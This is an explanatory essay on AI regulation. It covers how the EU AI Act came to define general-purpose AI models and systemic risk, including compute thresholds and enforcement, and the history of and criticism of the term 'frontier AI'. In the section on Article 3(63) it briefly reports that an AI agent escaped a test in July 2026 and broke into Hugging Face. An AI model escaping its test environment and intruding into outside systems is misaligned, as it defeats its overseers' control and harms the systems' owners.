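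Google's criticism of the vocabulary was harder to dismiss. By October 2023 the Parliament, the Council and the Commission were in their final negotiations, known as trilogues, and Spain held the Council presidency. The presidency's note of 17 October, the Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), outlined duties for all foundation models, more for "very capable foundation models" and others for "GPAI systems at scale", where GPAI means general-purpose AI. The provisional threshold for "at scale" was 10,000 registered business users or 45 million registered end users. Google asked what distinguished a foundation model that was not very capable from general-purpose AI. The plan distinguished models from systems but otherwise gave no clear answer.

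### November 2023

At the trilogue of 24 October, the negotiators seemed close to agreeing on this plan. According to DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023), some of the larger member states then tried to withdraw the tiers for foundation models, and talks broke down on 10 November.

On 18 November Italy, France and Germany, which led the resistance, circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023). They maintained, much as the industry associations had, that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such". They were willing to regulate general-purpose AI systems, but opposed "un-tested norms" for foundation models and any division of those models into two tiers. They proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead.

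The mandatory part was a model card, a document in which the developer would describe its model, with details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, studies of bias and the results of security testing. A governance body could check how developers used the cards, and companies could report breaches of the code. There would be no sanctions at first, but legislators could add them after another impact assessment if developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules during an observation period and didn't correct the breaches.

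The model card proposal answered only half of the downstream argument, and did so weakly. A card would have helped the ten-person company see faults it couldn't otherwise see, but it wouldn't have obliged the developer to fix them. A developer could also have gone some time without penalty for publishing a poor card.

In *AI Act at risk* (2023), the law firm Taylor Wessing attributed the three governments' "U-turn" to pressure from their domestic AI companies. In their own paper, the governments spoke of innovation and of helping European companies emerge in a global race. That fits Taylor Wessing's explanation but doesn't prove it, because a government may want to protect its industry without being asked.

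The Commission circulated a compromise on 19 November, one day after the joint paper. It replaced "foundation models" with "general-purpose AI models" and defined a general-purpose AI system as a system based on an AI model that can serve "a variety of purposes". DLA Piper notes that the Commission took up model cards and codes of practice, which the three governments had wanted. But it kept binding documentation duties for every general-purpose model and further duties for the most capable. Members of the Parliament, still using the term "foundation models", replied on 24 November that they could accept codes of practice only as a supplement to binding transparency rules for all such models.

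The *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), dated 6 December, changed the wording again. A general-purpose model now had to be one that "displays significant generality". The drafters also corrected "distinctive tasks" to "distinct tasks", which matters because the question was how many separate tasks a model could do, not how unusual they were. The text still used generative AI as an illustration, calling large generative models "a typical example" of the category. The drafters overlooked one remaining use of "foundation models", in a recital on copyright.

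The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December, after what Gstrein and colleagues call a 36-hour marathon. The final Act kept two tiers of duties for models, which the three governments had opposed. The Parliament largely won the argument over whether to regulate models, since providers must give downstream companies documentation about the model. The three countries had wanted codes of practice to replace the law, but the Act made them a means of complying with it.

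The downstream burden remains. Lenhart and colleagues give the example of a teacher who uses a language model to evaluate students. Because evaluating students can be a high-risk use, the teacher or the school might become the provider of a high-risk system and have to handle the required risk management and paperwork. The developer now has to share information about the model, but still doesn't have to make it fit for grading.

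### Why "general-purpose" won

The Spanish presidency justified the new term in its note of 28 November, again titled *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), writing that addressing general-purpose AI models "ensures that the approach is technology-neutral". The definitions support this. The Parliament's definition required training on broad data at scale, so a developer who achieved the same abilities by another method could have argued that the Act didn't apply. The compromise defines a model by what it can do and mentions self-supervised training on a large amount of data only as an example, introduced by the word "including".

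The drafts also show that the definition changed before the name did. The October note still used "foundation models", but suggested defining them as models "capable to competently perform a wide range of distinctive tasks". A month later the Commission used almost the same definition for "general-purpose AI models". Both definitions were based on the range of tasks a model can perform, which "general-purpose" describes more directly than "foundation". The presidency did not give this as a reason for changing the name, but it makes the change look less abrupt than it does from the dates alone.

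The name was also a compromise. The Council had used "general purpose" since the Slovenian draft, while the Parliament had insisted on regulating models. The presidency wrote that its proposal merged elements from both positions, and "general-purpose AI model" joins the Council's adjective to the Parliament's noun, but it would be a guess to say that anyone chose the term for that reason.

Commentators have offered other explanations. Gstrein and colleagues suggest that the flexibility of the final definition "might have ultimately been the deciding factor", and their caution is justified. A broad definition suited legislators who had already seen a new technology make their draft outdated. Pressure from French and German companies, if it was as strong as Taylor Wessing believed, would help explain why the three governments resisted binding duties. It explains the change of name less well,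 because the governments used "foundation models" throughout their own paper and objected to the rules, not the term.

The Act kept the Stanford group's idea but not the term "foundation model". A general-purpose model must also be one that developers can integrate "into a variety of downstream systems or applications", which is roughly what "foundation" was meant to convey.

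## General-purpose AI models with systemic risk: how the EU category works

Article 3(63) of the AI Act defines general-purpose AI models. Articles 3(64), 3(65) and 51 determine which of them pose systemic risk and therefore carry the heavier duties.

### Article 3(63), clause by clause

The definition applies to "an AI model", whether or not the developer trained it by self-supervision. The model must display "significant generality" and be "capable of competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". Most disputes will be about these words, because the Act doesn't say how many tasks make a wide range or how well a model must do them. Other firms must also be able to build the model into their products. The definition applies whether the provider offers the model as a download, through an API or as a physical copy.

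The definition ends by excluding models that developers use for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. This exclusion became a practical concern in July 2026, when an agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, as Soares (2026) reported in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The agent had escaped from a test. Zhang Ying, a legal commentator, argues in 虎嗅网's *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026) that the Act may not apply to unreleased models, because a provider's duties depend on placing the model on the market.

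The European Commission's guidelines of July 2025 close part of this gap. They count a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for something essential to a product it sells, or in a way that affects the rights of people in the EU. They also treat a model's lifecycle as beginning with the start of its main training run, so a provider that intends to release a model has to consider its risks well before release. But a company that trained a model purely for research and never supplied it to anyone could still argue that it had no obligations.

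### The 10^23 test

The Act does not specify how many tasks a model must be able to perform to count as general-purpose, so the guidelines offer their 10^23 FLOP test as a shortcut. To pass it, a model must also be able to generate language as text or speech, or turn text into images or video. Training a one-billion-parameter model on a great deal of data takes roughly 10^23 FLOP, and one of the Act's recitals treats such a model as sufficiently general. Using the rule of thumb of 6 FLOP per parameter per token, a model of that size reaches 10^23 FLOP after about 17 trillion tokens.

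The Commission had first proposed 10^22, as Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes in its comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The Commission raised the figure because the smaller models among its examples came from universities and non-profits that had trained them only for research.

The condition about outputs rests on the view that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. A weather model or a chess program trained with 10^24 FLOP therefore does not meet it. MuZero, the game-playing system that Gutierrez and colleagues wanted their definition to cover, presumably would not meet it either.

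The statutory definition still overrides this simplified test. A song generator trained with 10^24 FLOP passes the test because the Commission counts sung lyrics as speech, but it isn't general-purpose if it can only make music. A model that fails the test can still be general-purpose if it is exceptionally versatile, so there is some doubt about whether large scientific models, such as the protein model ESM3, qualify.

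This lower bar catches a lot of models. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 that used more than 10^23 FLOP, with another 126 possible, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not?*

### Two routes into the upper tier

Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model is in the systemic-risk tier if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models". The Commission takes this to mean being among the most advanced models, although a strict reading would cover only the best model in the world and its equals. The Commission also expects the standard to rise as models improve.

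A developer can't easily apply a moving comparison before it trains a model, so Article 51 presumes high-impact capabilities above 10^25 FLOP of cumulative training compute. "Cumulative" covers more than the main training run. Suppose a provider spends 6 × 10^24 FLOP on that run, 2 × 10^24 on generating private synthetic training data, and 2.5 × 10^24 on further training. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which exceeds the threshold. The compute spent on synthetic data counts even if the provider discarded most of that data. Safety testing and failed experiments don't count. The guidelines allow an error of 30% in the estimate, so a provider that reports 8 × 10^24 in good faith may really have used 1.04 × 10^25.

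The fixed compute threshold can include models that don't meet the moving definition and miss models that do. As training runs grow, more unremarkable models will cross 10^25. A strong model can also stay below it, for instance through distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a much larger one. The guidelines don't count the larger model's training toward the small model's total. If the small model matched the most advanced ones, it would still belong in the upper tier, and its provider would have the extra duties from that moment. But at present a provider must notify the Commission only when a model crosses the compute threshold or when the provider substantially modifies a model already in the tier, so the Commission might have to find such a small model itself.

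The Commission could then use the other route and designate the model. The criteria are in Annex XIII, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, compute, the kinds of input and output, benchmark results, autonomy, access to tools, and the number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the market once its provider has made it available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. A popular but middling model could therefore enter the tier because of its reach, but only if the Commission designates it.

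### Contesting the classification

*Article 52*, in the European Commission's online text, gives a provider two weeks to notify the Commission once its model meets the condition or the provider knows that it will. Since companies plan their compute in advance, under the guidelines they should estimate it before the main training run begins. When it notifies the Commission, the provider can argue that its model is an exception and poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results. The extra duties apply while the Commission considers the case.

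A provider's most promising argument against the classification is that its model isn't among the most advanced. Pointing to safeguards won't work, because the Commission regards them as a way of meeting the duties, not avoiding them. A model that could help someone make a pathogen stays in the upper tier however good its filters are. "With systemic risk" therefore describes what a model might do without its safeguards, and a model can carry the label even when its provider is managing the risk well.

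A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons. Article 52 sets out no similar review for a model that entered the tier on its capabilities and then fell behind its competitors. In theory the category follows the state of the art, but removing a model from it may be difficult.

### Firms that modify a model

The Act doesn't specify when fine-tuning another firm's model makes a downstream firm the provider of a new one. Under the guidelines, this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, that means more than 2 × 10^24 FLOP, or training on about 3.3 trillion more tokens. If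 the firm doesn't know the original compute and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model classed as having systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for any other general-purpose model.

The Commission concedes that few modifications currently reach the indicative threshold of a third of the original model's training compute. The rule spares a firm that fine-tunes a model on its legal files, which is surely right. It works much less well when a small change has a large effect. Training a model to stop refusing dangerous requests arguably changes its systemic risk significantly, but can take only a tiny fraction of the threshold amount.

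A modifier that qualifies must meet the ordinary duties only for its modification. If the original model was in the upper tier, the modifier must also meet the systemic-risk duties for the modified version.

### What providers must do

All providers of general-purpose models must write technical documentation, give downstream firms the information they need, adopt a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models do not have to provide the documentation for authorities and downstream firms, unless their models pose systemic risk.

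According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, providers of models with systemic risk must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate risks, report incidents, and secure the model and its hardware.

### What "systemic" meant before

Financial regulators used "systemic risk" for the danger that trouble spreads through a whole system. When the investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the damage reached lenders and funds around the world because they had lent to Lehman or to each other, or feared that they had. The 2010 EU regulation that set up the European Systemic Risk Board defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the internal market and the wider economy. The Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, identifies the banks that matter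 most by scoring them on their links with other institutions and how hard they would be to replace, as well as on size.

American legislators tried a simpler test for banks, based on assets, and their difficulty in choosing a cutoff is a warning for anyone setting a compute threshold. From 2010 the Dodd-Frank Act automatically put banks with at least $50 billion in assets under stricter supervision. Congress raised the threshold to $250 billion in 2018, after complaints that it caught regional banks whose failure would not endanger others. In 2023 Silicon Valley Bank failed with about $209 billion in assets, below the new threshold, and regulators invoked systemic risk to protect its depositors.

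The Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, extended the term "systemic risk" beyond finance. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess systemic risks from their services, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. The law doesn't define the term, but its use of it concerns size more than contagion, since a fault in a service that a tenth of the population uses affects society as a whole.

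The definition of systemic risk in Article 3(65) of the AI Act resembles those used in finance and the Digital Services Act. The risk must be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", much as losses spread between banks. It must also have a significant impact on the EU market, either through the models' reach or through actual or foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or "the society as a whole". This list is about as broad as the one in the Digital Services Act. Unlike the other two definitions, the AI Act's also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models.

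That condition excludes the risk most like systemic risk in banking. If thousands of products inherit difficulty with the word "not" from one base model, the failure is systemic in the financial sense, but BERT had that flaw in 2018, so it is hardly specific to the most advanced capabilities. Using a single chatbot to make a pathogen requires no value chain, yet it is among the standard examples of what the upper tier is for. "Systemic" in the AI Act mostly means "very large", and the "high-impact capabilities" condition determines which very large risks count.

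### Five broad concerns and four named risks

The voluntary code of practice that the European Commission released on 10 July 2025 is much more specific than Article 3(65). Its safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), requires its signatories to always assess four risks: a model helping people cause chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear harm; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation of people on a large scale; and loss of control, where humans can no longer reliably direct a model or shut it down.

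Discrimination is not on the code's compulsory list of risks. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) had cited "harmful discrimination or disinformation at scale" as an example of systemic risk, relying on a recital of the Act. Early drafts of the code put large-scale discrimination on the compulsory list, but the Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from March 2025, moved it to a list of risks for signatories to consider. Several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act then wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, to object that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had become voluntary.

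They had a case, because biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control are the main concerns of researchers who study the dangers of frontier models. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most prominent of these researchers, was among the independent experts who chaired the drafting. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, says the safety chapter shows what the EU expects of "frontier AI developers", a term the Act doesn't use. The code can't amend the Act, but ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice* (2025) calls it the "default and straightforward means" of demonstrating compliance, and the Commission has said that its enforcement against signatories will focus on whether they follow the code.

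Defenders of the code can point out that signatories must also look for risks beyond those four, across all five areas of concern in Article 3(65). They can also argue that discrimination isn't specific to the most advanced models, since a crude program for ranking job applicants can discriminate too, and that the Act already regulates such programs as high-risk systems.

But the argument from specificity would also rule out manipulation and hacking, since crude software can do both. Advanced models are new in how well they do them, and a model that advises hundreds of millions of people might likewise discriminate in ways that no ranking program could. The point about the open-ended search is better, and it means the code hasn't narrowed the legal definition. But companies will probably put most of their testing into the risks they can't leave out, so the code has narrowed what the term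 means in practice.

The Commission has since moved back a little towards the Act's wording. When enforcement began, its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) listed the code's four risks as examples and added "threats to fundamental rights".

### Enforcement since August 2026

Providers have had duties since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order a provider to reduce a risk, have a model withdrawn, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. On 11 September, after the incidents with OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

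The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, prefers to start with technical discussions, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, reports that providers of models with systemic risk also received questions about their extra duties. Soares put the office's staff at 145 in July, with 34 in the compliance team and 38 in the safety team. SaferAI, a non-profit that had urged the Commission to use its powers early, wanted the office to concentrate on the few providers with the most capable models.

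More staff wouldn't solve all of the EU AI Office's problems. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, argues that the office has little power over the definitions it enforces, because companies still largely decide what counts as safe and when they have tested enough. Lena proposes a public classification of these choices so that regulators could at least see and compare them.

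The threshold hasn't changed. The Digital Omnibus, the amending law of July 2026, postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, but the consolidated text of 27 July shows no amendment to Article 51. The Commission can change the threshold through a delegated act, without new legislation, and has said it might do so or add further thresholds to keep singling out the most advanced models.

The number of models in the upper tier is uncertain. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list and keep it up to date, subject to trade-secret protection, but no such list appears to be public. In 2024 the Commission spoke of a handful of companies. A statement by the experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter, included in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*, names OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus as examples. By June 2025, Epoch AI had identified more than 30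 models worldwide, from 12 developers, that it believed had used over 10^25 FLOP. That number must have grown since, although not every such model is on the EU market. Zhang reports that the August requests went to more than 30 providers, but this figure covers both tiers, and the Commission hasn't published their names.

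## Frontier AI: origins in the AI industry and objections to the word

While "general-purpose AI" emerged from negotiations between EU institutions, "frontier AI" came from the companies that build the most capable models and from researchers close to them. They first used "frontier" loosely, for whatever was most advanced at the time. It became a policy term in July 2023 through a research paper, a set of promises to the White House and a new industry body.

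### Early use

The phrase "frontier AI" is hard to date. *How the “Frontier” Became the Slogan of Uncontrolled AI* (2024), an essay by the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders published on Schneier on Security, traces it to 2018. BERT and similar models were the leading language models then, so the phrase can't have suggested the same dangers as it does today.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used the word in an argument about safety research. Its *Core views on AI safety* (March 2023) compared the likely impact of AI to that of the industrial and scientific revolutions and expressed doubt that it would go well. Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, later told the US Senate that the company exists largely because it believes "safety research on 'frontier' AI systems is necessary". Some problems may appear only in the most capable models, so safety researchers need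 such models to study. The argument also gives a company that worries about AI a reason to build the most advanced models.

Other companies used different terms. A Microsoft policy paper from May 2023 used "highly capable foundation models", according to a contributor to *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a forum essay for people who talk to policymakers about extreme risks.

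### The paper that made it a regulatory term

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) defined "frontier" and proposed rules for the models the term covered. Eight of the paper's 24 authors worked at or were affiliated with an AI developer: four with OpenAI, two with Google DeepMind, one with Microsoft and one with Cohere For AI. A ninth worked on the paper as a contractor for OpenAI. The rest came mostly from universities and think tanks, such as the Centre for the Governance of AI, and two came from the law firm Akin Gump. Three of the six lead authors came from OpenAI or Google DeepMind. The paper notes that authorship does not imply agreement with every claim or endorsement by any author's employer.

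The group defined frontier AI models as highly capable foundation models that could have dangerous capabilities "sufficient to pose severe risks to public safety". Their examples were helping a non-expert make biological or chemical weapons, producing highly persuasive personalised disinformation, carrying out cyberattacks of unprecedented power, and evading human control. Two years later, the EU's code of practice made it compulsory to assess four very similar risks.

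They gave three reasons to regulate such models. Dangerous abilities can appear without anyone expecting or noticing them. Once a model is in wide use, its developer can't reliably stop people from misusing it. Models can also spread quickly, which lets people get around the original developer's safeguards. They wanted safety standards, a duty to register with the government, and perhaps licences for releasing or even developing a frontier model. They considered industry self-regulation a first step but not enough.

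The definition leaves out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. Researchers had already used a drug-discovery program to search for poisons, and it generated more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues thought more targeted laws should deal with such programs. But a foundation model that someone could fine-tune into an equally dangerous narrow model would count as frontier AI.

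The definition also covers models that *could* be dangerous, because many of the proposed precautions would be taken before anyone has tested the finished model. The group didn't believe any model on the market in 2023 posed risks this severe, but they advised regulators to assume that the next generation might.

### The White House commitments and the Frontier Model Forum

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. These included testing new models for biological, cyber and societal risks, protecting the parameters of unreleased models from theft, and helping people recognise AI-generated images and sound. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought it notable that the announcement explicitly targeted frontier models.

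It did so through a scope clause in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), which applied promises about particular models only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". The examples of that frontier included GPT-4, Claude 2 and, for images, DALL-E 2. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank with two researchers who co-wrote the paper, pointed out that this left out every model that was only as good as GPT-4, and apparently narrower systems too. The clause also limited the promise to mark AI-generated images. A company could release a new image generator no better than DALL-E 2 without marking its output, even though a generator doesn't have to be the best available to make convincing fakes.

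The administration changed the clause in September. The new version, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers models more powerful than the best one from "the company making the commitment". Suppose company A's best model scores 60 on some overall measure and company B's scores 90. The commitments would apply to a new model from A that scores 70 but not to one from B that scores 75, even though B's is stronger. The July wording would have covered neither. The September clause is a sensible way to make each company test its own advances, but it no longer describes a frontier that the whole industry shares.

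The second commitment required the companies to establish or join a body that would develop standards for "frontier AI safety". Five days after the July announcement, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum. Their joint announcement, Google's *Frontier Model Forum*, defined frontier models as large-scale models that can handle many tasks and are more capable than "the most advanced existing models". Membership was open to organisations that "develop and deploy" such models. Read strictly, this makes little sense, because a company could meet the condition only at the moment of release, after which its model is itself one of the existing models.

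### Danger, rank and distance from the best

The Forum has since adopted a more workable definition. The Forum's *Our mission* defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms, on ordinary benchmarks or tests of high-risk capabilities, every other model that has been widely deployed for at least 12 months. The Forum deliberately made the definition wider than the current state of the art so that more organisations could contribute to its work.

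In January 2026, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that independent auditors check leading companies' safety and security claims. They defined frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on a broad set of general benchmarks. At least four people, including Anderljung and Brundage, worked on both this paper and the 2023 paper, but the new definition doesn't mention danger.

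Toby Shevlane and colleagues gave an earlier definition in a May 2023 paper on testing models for extreme risks. As Anderljung and colleagues quote it, a frontier model had to be close to or above the average of the most capable models and also differ from other models in scale, design or mix of abilities. The second condition reflects the idea that an unfamiliar model may behave unexpectedly even if it isn't the most capable.

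| Source | What makes a model "frontier" | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Shevlane and colleagues, May 2023 | Near the top in capability, and different from other models | The most capable existing models |
| Anderljung and colleagues, July 2023 | Possibly dangerous enough to threaten public safety severely | A level of harm |
| White House, July 2023 | More powerful overall | Every model already released |
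| White House, September 2023 | More powerful overall | The same company's best model |
| Google and partners, July 2023 | More capable, and able to do many tasks | The most advanced existing models |
| Frontier Model Forum, current | Better on benchmarks or high-risk tests | Models in wide deployment for at least 12 months |
| Brundage and colleagues, January 2026 | At most a year behind on general benchmarks | The state of the art |

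Each definition covers some models that the other excludes, so neither is simply stricter. If thorough tests of the best model in the world gave no reason to think that it could help anyone do serious harm, it would be a frontier model under the Forum's definition but not under that of Anderljung and colleagues. Their definition would include a new model that was only as good as the best of two years ago but could guide an amateur through making a nerve agent, while the Forum's would exclude it if models already a year old outperformed it.

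Definitions based on rank also have the odd effect of covering the most models when AI is improving fastest. If the best score on some benchmark rises from 50 to 80 in a year, every model that scores above 50 is at the frontier. If it rises only from 78 to 80, a model has to score above 78. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a slowdown would leave very few systems in scope.

*What Are Frontier AI Models?* (Sexton, 2026) notes that by spring 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI were limiting access to models that were especially good at hacking. The Forum's definition doesn't require a frontier model to outperform these restricted models, however capable they are, until they have been widely deployed for a year. The definition in the auditing paper has no such condition.

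### Why a binding definition is hard

Anderljung and colleagues conceded that their definition was too imprecise for a law. They tried to make it more precise in an appendix but found none of the approaches fully satisfying.

The proposed rules were meant to cover a model's development as well as its release, so a company would have to know before training whether they applied. Nobody can test the model at that stage, so the law would have to rely on the planned data, algorithms and compute. There is no rigorous way to predict particular dangerous abilities from these. But if the law's coverage depended on how dangerous a model is, a regulator would have to assess the danger before deciding whether it could require an assessment.

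Someone also has to decide how dangerous a model must be for the term to apply. An expert regulator could keep and update a list of dangerous capabilities, but might gradually expand it. Legislators could limit this by telling the regulator what to consider, such as the probability and scale of harm, though estimating these would be very difficult and contentious. The term "foundation model" also needs a more precise definition, since a law would have to say when training data counts as broad. The group suggested that it should cover many economically or strategically useful tasks, a test that a large crawl of the web would meet but weather records would not.

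The simplest proxy for danger is training compute, and the group gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a threshold, the figure California later adopted. They estimated that this much compute would cost around $100 million or more, so a developer that crossed the threshold could probably afford to comply. But as algorithms improve, models need less compute to reach the same ability. If that compute halved each year, a model as capable as one trained with 10^26 FLOP today would need 5 × 10^25 next year and 2.5 × 10^25 the year after, and a fixed threshold would miss both. The group suggested lowering the threshold by a formula as models improve on standard benchmarks, much as some laws adjust sums of money for inflation. A company could also publish a model just below the threshold, and somebody else could then train it past that point, so the group suggested light requirements for openly released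 models somewhat below the threshold.

They also considered regulating only models more capable than the best one known to be safe. The regulated group would then shrink as evidence of safety accumulated. But it's hard to tell in advance whether a new model will surpass an old one. The new model might use less compute and data but a better algorithm, and the regulator would need sensitive technical information to judge how much the difference matters.

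Even with a perfect test for danger, which models count as frontier would still change over time. A once-dangerous model may stop qualifying if society gets better at defending itself, for instance by repairing software faster. More efficient algorithms bring more models into the category, because they let developers with less compute build models with dangerous abilities. Under the Forum's definition, by contrast, a model drops out because its competitors have improved.

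Some of the paper's authors would have preferred to define frontier development without reference to danger, as the pursuit of new and broad capabilities, for example by using more training compute than any deployed system. That definition would be much easier to apply, but it would also cover harmless models, and the group wanted one tied closely to public safety so that the purpose of the rules was clear. They avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it for a broader class.

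### Who favoured the word

Whichever definition people use, "frontier" draws attention to the newest models and the few companies that can afford to train them, and in the 2023 paper also to severe harms that hadn't yet happened. This focus suited safety researchers, who could propose strict rules, including licences, for only part of the industry. Leading developers adopted the word for their association. Officials in Washington used it in the July commitments, and the British government made frontier AI the subject of its AI Safety Summit in November 2023.

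The word has since spread well beyond these definitions. Sexton, writing for the American think tank Third Way in May 2026, counted seven models as frontier, including Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V4. Sexton also called 10^25 FLOP the EU's threshold for "frontier models", though the AI Act doesn't use that term. The phrase is difficult for legislators to use because its precise meaning is "not self-evident", according to *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”*.

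### Conquest and expansion

Critics have objected to the word "frontier" itself as well as to its vagueness. Schneier and Sanders begin with the historian Frederick Jackson Turner, who in 1893 explained American history largely through westward expansion. From the 1980s, historians such as Patricia Nelson Limerick emphasised that white settlers had used the idea of the frontier to justify subjugating others. Schneier and Sanders call the idea a "permission structure" and see AI companies using a similar one. They compare companies that train models on copyrighted work, with an untested legal justification, to the gold miners of 1840s California, who trespassed on public land and still got to stake private claims to what they found. Another of their examples is that OpenAI paid dozens of Kenyans little more than a dollar an hour to process data that included graphic scenes of violence and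 abuse. Gina Helfrich also attacked the word in a 2024 article whose title urges readers to reject "so-called 'frontier AI'".

The comparison is a fair criticism of the companies but a much weaker criticism of the word, since the companies would presumably have used the same books and hired the same workers if everybody had said "advanced AI". Schneier and Sanders also mention the Electronic Frontier Foundation, whose founders used the metaphor for an organisation that defends civil liberties online.

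Their point is more convincing when it concerns expansion. People push frontiers forward, so the word can make further advances seem normal. The July commitments support this. Although they were a list of safety promises, in the eighth the companies promised to "develop and deploy frontier AI systems" to help with problems such as climate change and cancer. The review by the Institute for Law & AI raises a related concern that the term "AGI" (artificial general intelligence) can make such systems seem inevitable and shift debate from whether to build them to how to cope with them.

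But people also use the word to argue for restraint. Deseret News (2026) reported that in August 2026, 1,376 engineers and other experts who work on "frontier AI" at the leading companies signed an open letter asking for slower development until humans can ensure control of the models. They wanted "the option to buy time", though buying time still implies that development will eventually continue.

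### A compliment to the companies

Calling a company's model "frontier" means that the company leads its field, and the word also has flattering associations with discovery. The forum essay on policy terms acknowledges these positive connotations, which its author thinks partly explain the Frontier Model Forum's name. The author notes that the word is generally well received in Washington, citing President Kennedy's "New Frontier" and the more recently proposed "Endless Frontier Act", but warns that anyone who uses the industry's preferred term may seem more sympathetic to the industry. The Frontier Model Forum admits only companies that develop frontier models, so membership also marks a company as a leader in the field.

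The essay defends the word anyway, mainly because the alternatives are worse at identifying the best models of the moment. "Advanced AI" is neutral and free of jargon, but the speaker has to explain how advanced. "General-purpose AI" includes much weaker models. "AGI" and "superintelligence" remind many people of science fiction, and some critics consider "AGI" marketing hype. One commenter quoted in the essay uses "frontier AI" for systems "comparatively more advanced than pretty much all other AI systems" of their time, a meaning that is easy to understand.

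This is a good defence of the concept but a weaker one of the word. The essay suggests "highly capable foundation model" as a possible substitute, which a regulator could use to avoid flattering companies. But once the "frontier" label brings legal duties such as registration and outside testing, even a company that enjoys being called a leader has a reason to argue that its model falls just short.

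### Older models and present harms

Any definition of "frontier" based on rank has a serious problem, because a model doesn't become safer when a better one appears. According to the forum essay, models behind the frontier may become powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, and a larger and more varied group of people will have access to them. If this year's best model could help someone make a pathogen, next year's cheaper imitation might do so too, yet it might not count as frontier. The 2023 paper's definition handles this case better because it depends on what the model could do.

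Specialised systems create a similar gap. Brundage and colleagues admit that a system trained on certain kinds of data could be dangerous despite poor scores on general benchmarks. They suggest that a law could add separate thresholds for particular risks, and a system would qualify by exceeding any one of them.

Other harms don't require an advanced model. Sexton lists discrimination, scams, deepfakes and intimate images made without consent, and argues that rules for frontier models won't be enough. He prefers laws against the harmful act, such as the Take It Down Act, which makes distributing such images a federal crime in the United States. The Consumer Federation of America (2025) similarly argues that legislators should describe harms accurately and match rules to them, because a chatbot that talks to children needs different rules from an algorithm that sets prices.

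Anderljung and colleagues anticipated this objection in 2023, writing that their proposals were one part of a broader policy and that governments should urgently address the risks of existing systems. Governments can have both kinds of law, but legislators have limited time and may feel they have dealt with AI once they have regulated frontier models. Neither the 2023 paper nor a better definition of "frontier" can rule that out.

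However, a focus on frontier models can include harms that can happen now as well as future catastrophes, because the word "frontier" determines only which models a rule covers. Those drafting the rule still choose which harms it addresses. The July commitments included research on bias, discrimination and privacy. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to look at false medical information, addiction to AI and help with self-harm, alongside cyberattacks and stolen models. Such harms may affect more people when they come from the most widely used products.

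### Incumbents

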